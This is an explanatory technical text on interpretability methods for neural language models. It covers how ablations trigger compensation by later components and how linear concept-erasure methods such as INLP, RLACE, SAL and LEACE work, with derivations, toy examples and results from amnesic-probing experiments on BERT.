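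They therefore changed the signal by degrees, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on the current prompt and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ corresponds to the dose

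$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it midway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose the activations are 6 and 2. Then $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$, so zeroing has a dose of $2(4-0)/(-4) = -2$, which overshoots the opposite class at −1. For the partner prompt, $\Delta$ changes sign:

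| Neuron set to | Dose on the prompt with activation 6 | Dose on the prompt with activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing more than reverses the signal on one prompt and exaggerates it on the other, rather than removing it from either. The dose also depends on how far apart the activations are. With activations of 5 and 3, the midpoint is still 4, but zeroing the neuron on the first prompt now has a dose of −4. Mean ablation has an average dose of 0 if the reference set is balanced between the classes, but its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on individual pairs.

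To see how a later neuron or direction $r$ responds, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a dose, then replace $r$'s activation with its value on the partner prompt under the matching dose. The resulting loss in the margin between the right and wrong verdicts is $r$'s contribution, $E_r$. For doses between −1 and +1, they find that approximately

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

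The constant $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core carries no signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how $r$ responds to the core. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted values on true statements are $\text{own}_r = -0.33$ and $\gamma_r = -0.73$. The neuron therefore pushes against the correct verdict by 1.06 in the intact model and by 0.33 at the midpoint, but pushes toward it by 0.40 when the core has its partner's value. A researcher who measured only the last case would report that the neuron had started to compensate for the change in the core.

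Of 81 later directions, 68 followed the law, meaning that their slopes differed reliably from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays, because a relay's contribution falls along with the core's signal. These proportions are weak evidence about networks in general, because the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. They also tested the ten heads of the indirect object circuit that lie downstream of two name movers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights, and head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope.

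The evidence for a smooth response is stronger than for a straight line. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and +1 predicted the results at −0.5 and +0.5 fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. But a quadratic curve through the same three points had about one-sixth of the squared error, relative to the measurement uncertainty. Beyond −1 the response levels off. Apart from the GPT-2 test, the study covers one task and one token position. It also doesn't rule out components that contribute nothing in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

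### One law or several mechanisms

A shared linear law would be compatible with Rushing and Nanda's account of the mechanisms, because the slope describes how much a component's contribution changes, whatever the cause. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 and several backup heads all have negative slopes, but McDougall and colleagues showed that they change in different ways: head 10.7, a negative head, suppresses less, while the backup heads start attending to the name. Normalisation and the softmax also produce compensation without any opposing component.

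The law explains some of the noise. If each random replacement delivers a different dose, the response should vary between draws even when the slope is fixed. Differences in dose cannot explain everything Rushing and Nanda observed, because normalisation also varies between tokens. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation. This does not directly contradict the 30% estimate, because swapping in a partner's activation need not shorten the stream as removing a head does.

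For now, the most defensible view is that much apparent self-repair is existing opposition that an ablation releases, and that it arises in several ways. We don't know how far this extends beyond verdicts and names.

### Experiments that allow for compensation

The first step is to measure direct and total effects on the same inputs. The researcher caches the output of every later component in a clean run, then ablates the component while holding those outputs and the normalisation divisors at their clean values. The resulting drop in the score is the direct effect, and the drop from an ordinary ablation is the total effect. The held outputs still include any information that later components read from the ablated component in the clean run, so a drop of zero rules out only a direct contribution to the output.

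If the total effect of an ablation is much smaller than its direct effect, the researcher can find the source of the compensation by holding one later component or group fixed at a time and letting the rest respond. The extra loss measures the repair it provided. Holding only the normalisation divisors fixed shows how much of the recovery comes from rescaling. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the divisors were fixed, so rescaling was not the main cause there.

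Researchers can test for both self-repair and redundancy by removing the suspected backups together with the original component and comparing the joint drop with the sum of the separate drops. For the name movers and their backups, the joint drop was 1.9 times that sum. To find candidates, *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures each head's effect with the name movers present and with them absent, then ranks heads by the increase. This takes 284 passes over the prompts for the 141 remaining heads. It ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The test somewhat favours the new method because Wang and colleagues had chosen the backups by their effect after the same removal.

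A joint removal needs a control, because removing more heads usually does more damage. One option is to remove an equally large random set along with the original component. Another is to replace the original component with others that cause a similar drop. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* used other sets of three heads matched in this way, the ranking no longer picked out the name movers' backups. Larger removals aren't always more harmful, though. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by 4.75, and the remaining heads then favoured the wrong name.

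Varying the size of the intervention helps distinguish a response that was already present from one that switches on. With paired prompts, the researcher can move the activation a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the way to its partner's value (doses of 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1) and record the later component's contribution at each step. A steady change suggests the response was already present, while a flat stretch followed by a sudden rise suggests a threshold. A curve may also come from a third component. When Ahmad and colleagues moved only the name movers in GPT-2 small, the response of head 11.10 fell and then rose. When they moved head 10.7 as well, a straight line fitted the response with an $R^2$ of 0.97, up from 0.41.

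## How linear concept erasure works

Concept erasure starts from labelled activations. In the keys example, a researcher would run the model on many sentences, record the residual stream at the last token before the verb, and label each vector singular or plural. An erasure method fits an edit to these vectors and labels, and the researcher can then apply the edit to activations from new sentences without labelling them.

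The simplest edit is the projection from the earlier GPT-2 code, which removes each vector's component along $\delta$, the difference between the average plural and singular vectors. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) call this method mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. It gives both classes the same average because it maps $\delta$ to zero.

A toy case is useful for comparing the methods. Suppose an activation has only two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with mean zero and covariance matrix

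$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the class means differ only in the first entry, so $\delta$ points along $(1, 0)$. Mean projection sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$.

### Iterative nullspace projection

An older method removes the direction that a trained classifier uses. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, has three steps:

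1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project every activation onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors on which its weights give zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

With two classes, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, which assigns one fixed vector to each word. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

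INLP needs many rounds because a classifier's weights don't generally point along the difference between the class means. In the toy case, a least-squares classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which points along $(2, -1)$. The second entry gets a negative weight, although its mean is the same in both classes, because subtracting some of $x_2$ cancels variation in $x_1$ unrelated to the class. Projecting out $(2, -1)$ leaves every activation on the line through $(1, 2)$, where the class means still differ by $(0.2, 0.4)$ for every unit of the original difference. A second round removes that direction too, which maps every activation to zero.

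Ravfogel and colleagues used support vector machines, classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that the points on the outside of each class determine this gap, so most of the two classes can remain well separated after the projection. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, observed a similar problem with logistic regression on BERT, an early transformer language model. The directions in the classifier's weights predicted gender as well as the full vectors did, but much of the gender information was also available outside those directions.

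The number of rounds INLP needs is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, give a case where one of two independent coordinates determines the label and INLP needs one round. Adding a multiple of the irrelevant coordinate to the relevant one raises this to two rounds, even though no information is lost, since a linear probe can undo the mixing.

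INLP's extra rounds also remove unrelated information. On GloVe word vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed one mean projection to remove the concept, while INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds. When they followed mean projection with random projections, they reproduced INLP's other effects on the vectors. A change in a model's behaviour after INLP may therefore come from later rounds that have little to do with the concept.

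### Adversarial and spectral erasure

RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) looks for the projection that makes even the best probe fail. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions to remove, $k$, in advance. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a game over the probe's weights $\theta$ and the projection $P$:

$$\min_\theta \max_P \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\, \theta^\top P x_n\big).$$

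Here $\ell$ is the probe's loss on the label $y_n$. Training alternates between gradient steps on $\theta$ to lower the loss and gradient steps on $P$ to raise it. Projections of a fixed rank are awkward to optimise over, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes such averages.

For least-squares regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction given by the covariance between the activations and the target. With two classes this direction is $\delta$, so the solution is the same as mean projection. The 2022 paper gives no formula for logistic regression, and its search comes with no guarantee, but the search worked well on BERT. Removing one dimension with RLACE reduced a probe's accuracy on gender from 99.32% to 52.48%, slightly below the 53.52% from always guessing the more common gender.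 One round of INLP reduced it only to 98.98%. INLP needed about 100 rounds to match RLACE, and by then accuracy at predicting a person's profession had fallen from 79.14% to 71.94%, compared with 78.86% after RLACE.

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which needs no training. SAL computes the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which has a row for each entry of the activation and a column for each label. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly they covary with the labels, and SAL projects out the first $k$.

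With two classes and centred data, only one direction, again $\delta$, has any covariance with the label, so SAL and mean projection are the same edit. In Shao and colleagues' test on GloVe, however, removing one direction did not change a gender classifier's accuracy, while removing two reduced it to 50.2%. This is probably because the data were not centred. Without centring, the first direction can be mostly the average that both classes share.

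| Method | What it fits | Dimensions removed for two classes | Guarantee on the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | a series of classifiers | one per round, often dozens | each classifier fails once its direction is gone |
| RLACE | a probe and a projection, against each other | $k$, often 1 | none for classification |
| Mean projection | the class means | 1 | equal class means |
| SAL | the cross-covariance matrix | 1 if centred | equal class means, if $k$ covers every direction that covaries with the labels |

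### Linear guardedness

The earlier result, that every linear probe fails exactly when the class means are equal, holds for probes trained in the usual ways. Let $X$ be the activation and $Z$ its class. Class $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and makes up a share $p_i$ of the data, and the overall mean is $\mu$. A linear probe $b + WX$ gives each class a score, and a loss $L$ compares the scores with the true class. The activations linearly guard the concept if, for every loss that is convex in the scores, no choice of $W$ and $b$ gives a lower average loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error, the logistic loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

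*LEACE* proves the equivalence, and the argument is short. First suppose that all class means are equal. For a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so within class $i$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + WX,\, i) \mid Z = i\big] \;\ge\; L(b + W\mu_i,\, i) \;=\; L(b + W\mu,\, i).$$

Averaged over the classes, the probe's loss is at least as high as the loss from always predicting $b + W\mu$, so no linear probe can do better than the best constant prediction.

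Now suppose that the mean of some class $i$ differs from $\mu$. Take the cross-entropy loss and start from the best constant guess, which gives each class its true share $p_i$ as a probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class $i$ is $p_i - 1$ when the true class is $i$ and $p_i$ otherwise. Multiplying by $X$ and averaging gives the gradient for that class's weights at $W = 0$:

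$$p_i\mu - p_i\mu_i = p_i(\mu - \mu_i).$$

This is not zero, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss, and a linear probe beats the constant.

The link to covariance takes one more line. Let $Z_i$ be 1 for members of class $i$ and 0 for everything else. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z_i) = \mathbb{E}[X Z_i] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Z_i] = p_i(\mu_i - \mu),$$

which is zero exactly when class $i$ has the overall mean. Equal class means, zero covariance with the labels and linear guardedness are three ways of stating the same condition.

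Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Suppose ten activations of one class are all at 0, while nine of the other class are at 1 and one is at −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression can't achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a positive example above a negative one. Classes with equal means can also differ in spread, which a nonlinear probe can detect, as *MANCE* (2026) notes.

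### The smallest edit that works

Consider edits of the form $r(x) = Px + b$. The covariance between the edited activations and the labels is $P\Sigma_{XZ}$, so the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0.$$

Mean projection and replacing every activation with zero both meet this condition. Of all the edits that meet it, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change, $\mathbb{E}\lVert r(X) - X\rVert^2$. LEACE has four steps.

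**Centring** subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the data. Moving the mean would change the data more without helping to hide the classes, so the best edit leaves the mean unchanged.

**Whitening** multiplies the centered activations, $x - \mu$, by $W = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$, the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. (This $W$ is unrelated to the probe's weights above.) The entries of the result, $y = W(x - \mu)$, are uncorrelated and have variance 1.

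**Project.** Whatever the edit subtracts from $x$, we can write it as $By$ for some matrix $B$. Whitening makes the cost easy to calculate, because $\mathbb{E}\lVert By\rVert^2$ is now just the sum of the squared entries of $B$. To cancel the covariance with the labels, the subtracted part must have the same covariance with them as $x$ does:

$$B\,(W\Sigma_{XZ}) = \Sigma_{XZ} = W^{-1}(W\Sigma_{XZ}).$$

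So $B$ has to act like $W^{-1}$ on the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, which are the whitened directions that covary with the labels. The condition doesn't constrain $B$ on directions perpendicular to these, and subtracting nothing there changes the representation least. The solution is therefore $B = W^{-1}\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$.

**Unwhiten.** The factor $W^{-1}$ returns the projected part to the original coordinates, where the edit subtracts it:

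$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mu).$$

The pseudoinverse $W^+$ replaces $W^{-1}$ to allow for directions in which the activations never vary. *LEACE* also proves that this edit is the smallest under every squared distance that comes from an inner product, not only Euclidean distance.

For two classes, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \big(q \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,\delta, \qquad q = \frac{\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta}{\delta \cdot \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\delta}.$$

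The vector $q$ points in the direction of the least-squares classifier's weights. LEACE uses this direction to set how much to subtract, but subtracts along $\delta$. A round of INLP with the same classifier uses the classifier's direction for both, while mean projection uses $\delta$ for both. Only edits that subtract along $\delta$ can make the class means equal, so INLP's first round leaves them unequal.

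### The two-dimensional case

For the toy covariance matrix, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \tfrac13(2, -1)$ and $\delta \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \tfrac23$, so $q = (1, -\tfrac12)$. LEACE therefore subtracts $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$ from the first entry and leaves the second alone:

$$(x_1, x_2) \;\to\; \big(\tfrac12 x_2,\; x_2\big).$$

The mean squared change is the variance of $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$, which is $2 - 1 + \tfrac12 = 1.5$. Mean projection deletes $x_1$, so its mean squared change is the variance of $x_1$, which is 2.

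We can check the four steps on the point $(3, 2)$. The mean is zero, so centring changes nothing. Whitening gives about $(1.94, 0.94)$, and projecting that onto $W\delta$ gives $(1.58, -0.42)$. Unwhitening the projection gives $(2, 0)$, and subtracting this from $(3, 2)$ leaves $(1, 2)$, which matches the formula.

| Edit | $(3, 2)$ becomes | Mean squared change | Are the class means equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
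| INLP, one least-squares round | $(1.4, 2.8)$ | 1.2 | no |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0, 0)$ | 4 | yes |
| Mean projection or SAL | $(0, 2)$ | 2 | yes |
| LEACE | $(1, 2)$ | 1.5 | yes |

Mean projection is orthogonal, meaning that it moves each point at right angles to the line on which the point lands. LEACE is usually oblique, meaning that it moves points at some other angle. An orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point on a given line, but guardedness doesn't fix which line to use. It requires only that the edit turn $\delta$ into zero, so LEACE can project onto a line that passes closer to the data.

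In the toy case, $x_2$ predicts part of $x_1$, with a slope of $\tfrac12$ (their covariance divided by the variance of $x_2$). Mean projection discards this part along with the rest of $x_1$. LEACE replaces $x_1$ with the prediction from $x_2$, which carries no linear information about the class because $x_2$ has the same mean in both classes. If the entries were uncorrelated and had equal variance, $x_2$ would predict none of $x_1$, and LEACE would reduce to mean projection, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

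LEACE makes the smallest change on average, but not for every point. Mean projection leaves $(0, 2)$ unchanged, while LEACE moves it to $(1, 2)$. This makes the vector longer, which an orthogonal projection about the origin can never do. When the LEACE researchers applied the edit at every layer of a language model, activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by checking whether the edit increases the total variance and, if so, mixing its matrix with that of the orthogonal projection until the total returns to its original value. The mixture still gives exact guardedness, because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ also satisfies it.

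Two variants use extra information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) chooses where points land so that the activations keep their covariance with a second label, such as the task the model has to perform. The change can be even smaller if the concept label is available for every input at the time of the edit. "Oracle" LEACE then shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. If the toy classes were equally common, with means at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, every point would move by 1, giving a mean squared change of 1 instead of 1.5.

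### Several classes and continuous properties

With $k$ classes, the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ are the vectors $p_i(\mu_i - \mu)$, which add up to zero. At most $k - 1$ of them are therefore independent, so LEACE removes at most $k - 1$ dimensions. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, it removed 17. INLP trains a classifier with 18 rows of weights in each round, and had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds. A classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one.

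LEACE can also erase a continuous property, such as the spatial extent of a galaxy, without dividing it into classes. The researcher puts the property's value in $Z$ and uses the same formula, which removes one dimension per property. The guarantee is narrower than for classes because it covers only least-squares regression. After erasure, no linear fit can predict the value with lower squared error than its mean does. However, an activation that is high for both very small and very large galaxies may have zero covariance with size. LEACE would then leave it untouched, and a probe could still use it to separate medium galaxies from the rest.

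Erasing many properties at once can erase the activations entirely. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) erased 32 continuous features, which removed 32 dimensions. If there are as many properties as entries in the activation and $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is invertible, the only matrix with $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ is $P = 0$, which erases everything. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example where LEACE does this even though the covariances responsible are small.

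### How much data the estimates need

LEACE needs estimates of $\mu$, $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{XZ}$. A program can accumulate all three in one pass over the data, without storing the activations. For the 768-entry vectors of the standard BERT model, $\Sigma_{XX}$ has 295,296 distinct values. Errors in this matrix make the edit larger than necessary, but they don't affect guardedness, which depends on $\Sigma_{XZ}$ alone.

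The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. As He and colleagues point out, a linear probe trained and tested on that same data will score at chance by construction, so the result doesn't show whether the erasure works on new inputs. Naowarat and colleagues used separate data for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing the probe. LEACE still erased gender and profession almost perfectly in BERT, but it left readable information in HuBERT, a speech model.

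Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, calculate how much should remain. Mean projection, SAL and LEACE all delete the estimated difference between the class means, which is the true difference plus sampling noise. When the noise has the same size in every direction, the share of the squared distance between the classes that survives on new data is approximately

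$$\frac{d}{d + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\theta^2}{2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $n$ is the number of examples per class, and $\theta$ is the distance between the true means in standard deviations.

An eraser fitted on a limited sample can leave a lot of information about the concept. Suppose two equally common classes have the same bell-shaped spread in 768 dimensions, with means four standard deviations apart, so that the best linear probe is right 98% of the time. By this formula, if the eraser were fitted on 1,000 examples per class, a probe could still reach about 72% accuracy on new data. With 10,000 examples per class, it could still reach about 58%.

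Matched pairs, such as the same sentence with a singular and a plural subject, can reduce the noise because their shared content cancels out. The examples also need to be independent. Aimoldin and colleagues tested their predictions on sleep recordings from two devices, treating the device used as the concept. Fitting on 128 recordings from one person left 69% of the difference between devices in new people, while fitting on 32 people left 12.5%. Fitting on thousands of tokens from a few documents could mislead a researcher in the same way.

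### Erasing gender from BERT's vectors

*LEACE* tests the method on short biographies, each labelled with a profession and a binary gender. BERT turns each biography into one vector at its last layer, and a logistic regression classifier predicts the profession from that vector. The measure of bias is the true-positive gap, which for each profession is the share of women in that profession whom the classifier labels correctly, minus the same share for men. The overall figure is the root mean square of these gaps across professions.

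Erasing gender lowered profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the true-positive gap from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between the gap in each profession and the proportion of women in it fell from 0.867 to 0.392. The classifier had evidently been using gender to predict profession, but most of the information useful for the task was elsewhere in the vector.

Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap also rose, to 0.158. Erasure had made the average vector for women equal to the average for men over the whole dataset, but not within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned in the INLP paper that gender might still be predictable among nurses, for example, after an edit that hides it in the data as a whole. As with fine-tuning after layer removal, the result before refitting is the one that matters for locating information. Even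 that result applies only to the classifier that reads BERT's last layer. To find out whether BERT itself uses gender, a researcher would have to erase it at an earlier layer and run the rest of the network.

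## Running a concept-erasure experiment

An eraser becomes an experiment when the rest of the model runs on the edited activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP in this way to ask which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts words. With checks that later work has added, the procedure has six steps:

1. Train a linear probe to confirm that the concept can be read at the site.
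2. Fit an eraser to labelled activations from that site.
3. Train a new probe on erased activations and test it on held-out data, to confirm that the concept is gone.
4. Run the model with the eraser in place and measure the change in its behaviour.
5. Repeat step 4 with control edits.
6. Give the model the concept's true labels and see whether its performance returns.

Barez and colleagues point out that amnesic probing assumes both that a probe can read the concept and that the eraser removes nothing else. Step 1 tests the first assumption. The second is often false, so steps 5 and 6 are needed.

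### Before running the edited model

If the first probe does no better than a constant guess, the experiment stops there, because a linear eraser would have nothing to remove.

The researcher also has to decide what the erased state means. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent. It treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender or occupation, which have no "absent" value. This is too strict when the goal is to test whether a model uses a concept. Erasing grammatical number from the representation of "keys" doesn't produce a noun without number, but it does hide the number from linear probes, and the researcher can then test whether the model gets worse at choosing the verb form. The experiment can't show how the model would have behaved if the noun had been singular, which requires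 a counterfactual pair.

The eraser, the new probe and the final test each need their own examples, because a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser is guaranteed to fail. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) describes a workable split for a small dataset of 200 examples, with 120 for fitting the eraser, 40 for selecting and fitting the probe, and 40 for testing it. The roles rotate over five folds. A stricter version keeps examples from the same instruction template together. In the keys experiment, all sentences built on "The … to the cabinet" would go in the same set.

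Comparing the new probe's loss with that of a constant guess is better than relying on accuracy. In the data Elazar and colleagues used, the most common named-entity label covers 86% of tokens, so a probe with 86% accuracy may have learned nothing.

### What BERT lost

BERT reads a whole sentence at once and learns by predicting words that have been replaced by a mask token. In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues left all the words visible, so the model only had to reproduce each word from its last-layer activation. They erased one property at a time from that activation, running INLP until its classifier's accuracy came within one percentage point of the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The random edit in the table removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

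| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Words correct, intact | Words correct, erased | Words correct, random edit | Words correct, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
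| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Phrase boundaries are another example of information that a probe can read but BERT doesn't seem to use. A probe found them with 83–85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet erasing them slightly improved word prediction. BERT may still use them at an earlier layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085), although six points are too few to establish much.

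The result for coarse part of speech, which has 12 classes such as noun and verb, is the most convincing. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while the random edit lowered it by fewer than five. The mistakes were also of the kind expected from losing part-of-speech information. When Elazar and colleagues masked the words, erasure lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. General damage would also lower accuracy, but it would be less likely to make BERT predict a verb such as "rotate" in place of "and".

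The drops don't show which properties matter most, because INLP removed 738 directions for dependency labels and only 22 for the ends of phrases. Elazar and colleagues explicitly decline to compare properties this way.

### What each control excludes

Erasing a random subspace of equal rank tests whether performance drops merely because the model lost that many dimensions. If this lowers performance as much as erasing the concept subspace does, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the concept.

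A random edit of the same rank can still change the activations less than the targeted edit does. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space carries, on average, 1/768 of the activations' variance, while a concept direction may carry far more. The targeted edit can appear to matter more for this reason alone. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) instead used random edits matched in energy. Erasing negation at BERT's layer 11 reduced the distance between paired sentences by 9.9%, while the matched edits changed it by about 0.1%. This shows that the direction matters for the geometry of the activations, but showing that the model uses it also requires a behavioural measure.

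One random subspace may also be unusually harmless or harmful, so it is better to draw several. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which studies how a persona given to a language model influences unrelated answers, draws 20 for each model. To pass its check, erasing the targeted subspace must remove more than half of that influence, while the random subspaces must have a median effect below 10% and a 95th percentile below 20%. Side effects are also limited to 0.10. One of five models exceeded that limit by 0.003, so it did not pass.

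Shuffled labels control for the fitting procedure. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, fits a new eraser in the same way and runs the model with it. The shuffled classes differ only through sampling noise, which is largest along the directions in which activations vary most. For mean projection and similar methods, the shuffled eraser therefore usually removes more variance than a random subspace would, which makes it a stricter control.

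For text, the shuffling should assign a label to each occurrence of a word separately. Hewitt and Liang's control task instead gives every occurrence of a word the same label. Erasing those labels removes the model's ability to tell one arbitrary group of words from another, which it needs to predict words. When Elazar and colleagues erased them, the damage was between what the random and targeted edits caused. They argued that a drop here is weak evidence about whether part of speech matters.

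Restoring the true labels tests whether the eraser also removed information correlated with the concept. Part of speech, for example, is related to a word's position in the sentence, and erasing a random subspace does not control for that. Elazar and colleagues attached a learned 32-entry vector for the correct label to each erased activation, then retrained the word-prediction layer with the rest of BERT frozen. If accuracy returns, the missing labels are enough to explain the drop, but if it doesn't, as with dependency labels, the eraser also removed other useful information.

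The right baseline for this test is an intact model given the same labels and retraining. Labels and retraining alone raised accuracy by 3–4 points, so full recovery means about 97–98%, not 94%. With masked words, the erased model with restored part-of-speech labels scored 66%, compared with 57% for the intact model, because the labels gave the hidden word's true part of speech, which BERT never had. Recovery also doesn't rule out that the eraser removed unrelated information that the labels happen to compensate for.

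### A criterion stated in full

With several controls and many concepts, a researcher can always find some comparison that favours a result. Stating in advance what counts as success prevents this. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives a complete example. It examines three networks pretrained on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, on five clinical tasks such as sleep staging. For each network and task, it tests 63 features that clinicians and researchers already use, such as the power in a frequency band. A feature counts as causally used if it meets four conditions:

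1. On validation data, a probe can read the feature. Its $R^2$ must be at least 0.04 and exceed by at least 0.01 what probes achieve on shuffled or random targets, and it must pass two smaller checks.
2. On test data, erasing the feature lowers the task score, and the 95% interval for the drop lies above zero.
3. The drop stays significant after a correction for testing 63 features at once, with a false discovery rate below 5%.
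4. The drop is larger than the one from erasing a random subspace.

Of the 945 combinations of network, task and feature, 648 met all four conditions, 199 met the first condition, readability, but not the others, and 98 were not readable. The splits keep each person's recordings in one set, so the results don't depend on recognising individuals.

The criterion is clear but lenient. Condition 4 accepts any positive difference from the control. The random subspace has one dimension for each of the feature's columns in the data, but the eraser may remove a different number of dimensions. The erasers fitted to shuffled and random targets don't affect the verdict. Neither does the probe that checks whether the erasure worked, so a feature can pass even if its eraser failed that check. The eraser is an orthogonal projection like SAL's, without LEACE's whitening, so it may change more than it has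 to.

The experiment erases each feature only at the layer where a probe reads it best. The model may use the feature most at a different layer, so "readable but unused" here means only that the model doesn't use the feature at the layer where it was erased.

### The same test with three erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment for three of the properties. Probes trained on the edited activations scored close to or below the rate of always guessing the most common label, so all three methods largely hid the concepts. The effects on word prediction were very different (the intact model scores 94.12%):

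| Edit | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 | 14.6 | 72.95 |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.67 | 4.86 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 65.39 | 86.87 |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 93.98 | 93.85 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 70.96 | 90.18 |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.71 | 94.01 | 93.95 |

With INLP, the random edit did more damage than the targeted one for two of the three properties, so the test fails for those two. With mean projection and LEACE, the targeted edit did more damage for all three properties, and the random edits did almost none. Restoring the labels supports the same conclusion, since it brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87.1% for dependency labels and 92.2% for fine part of speech after INLP.

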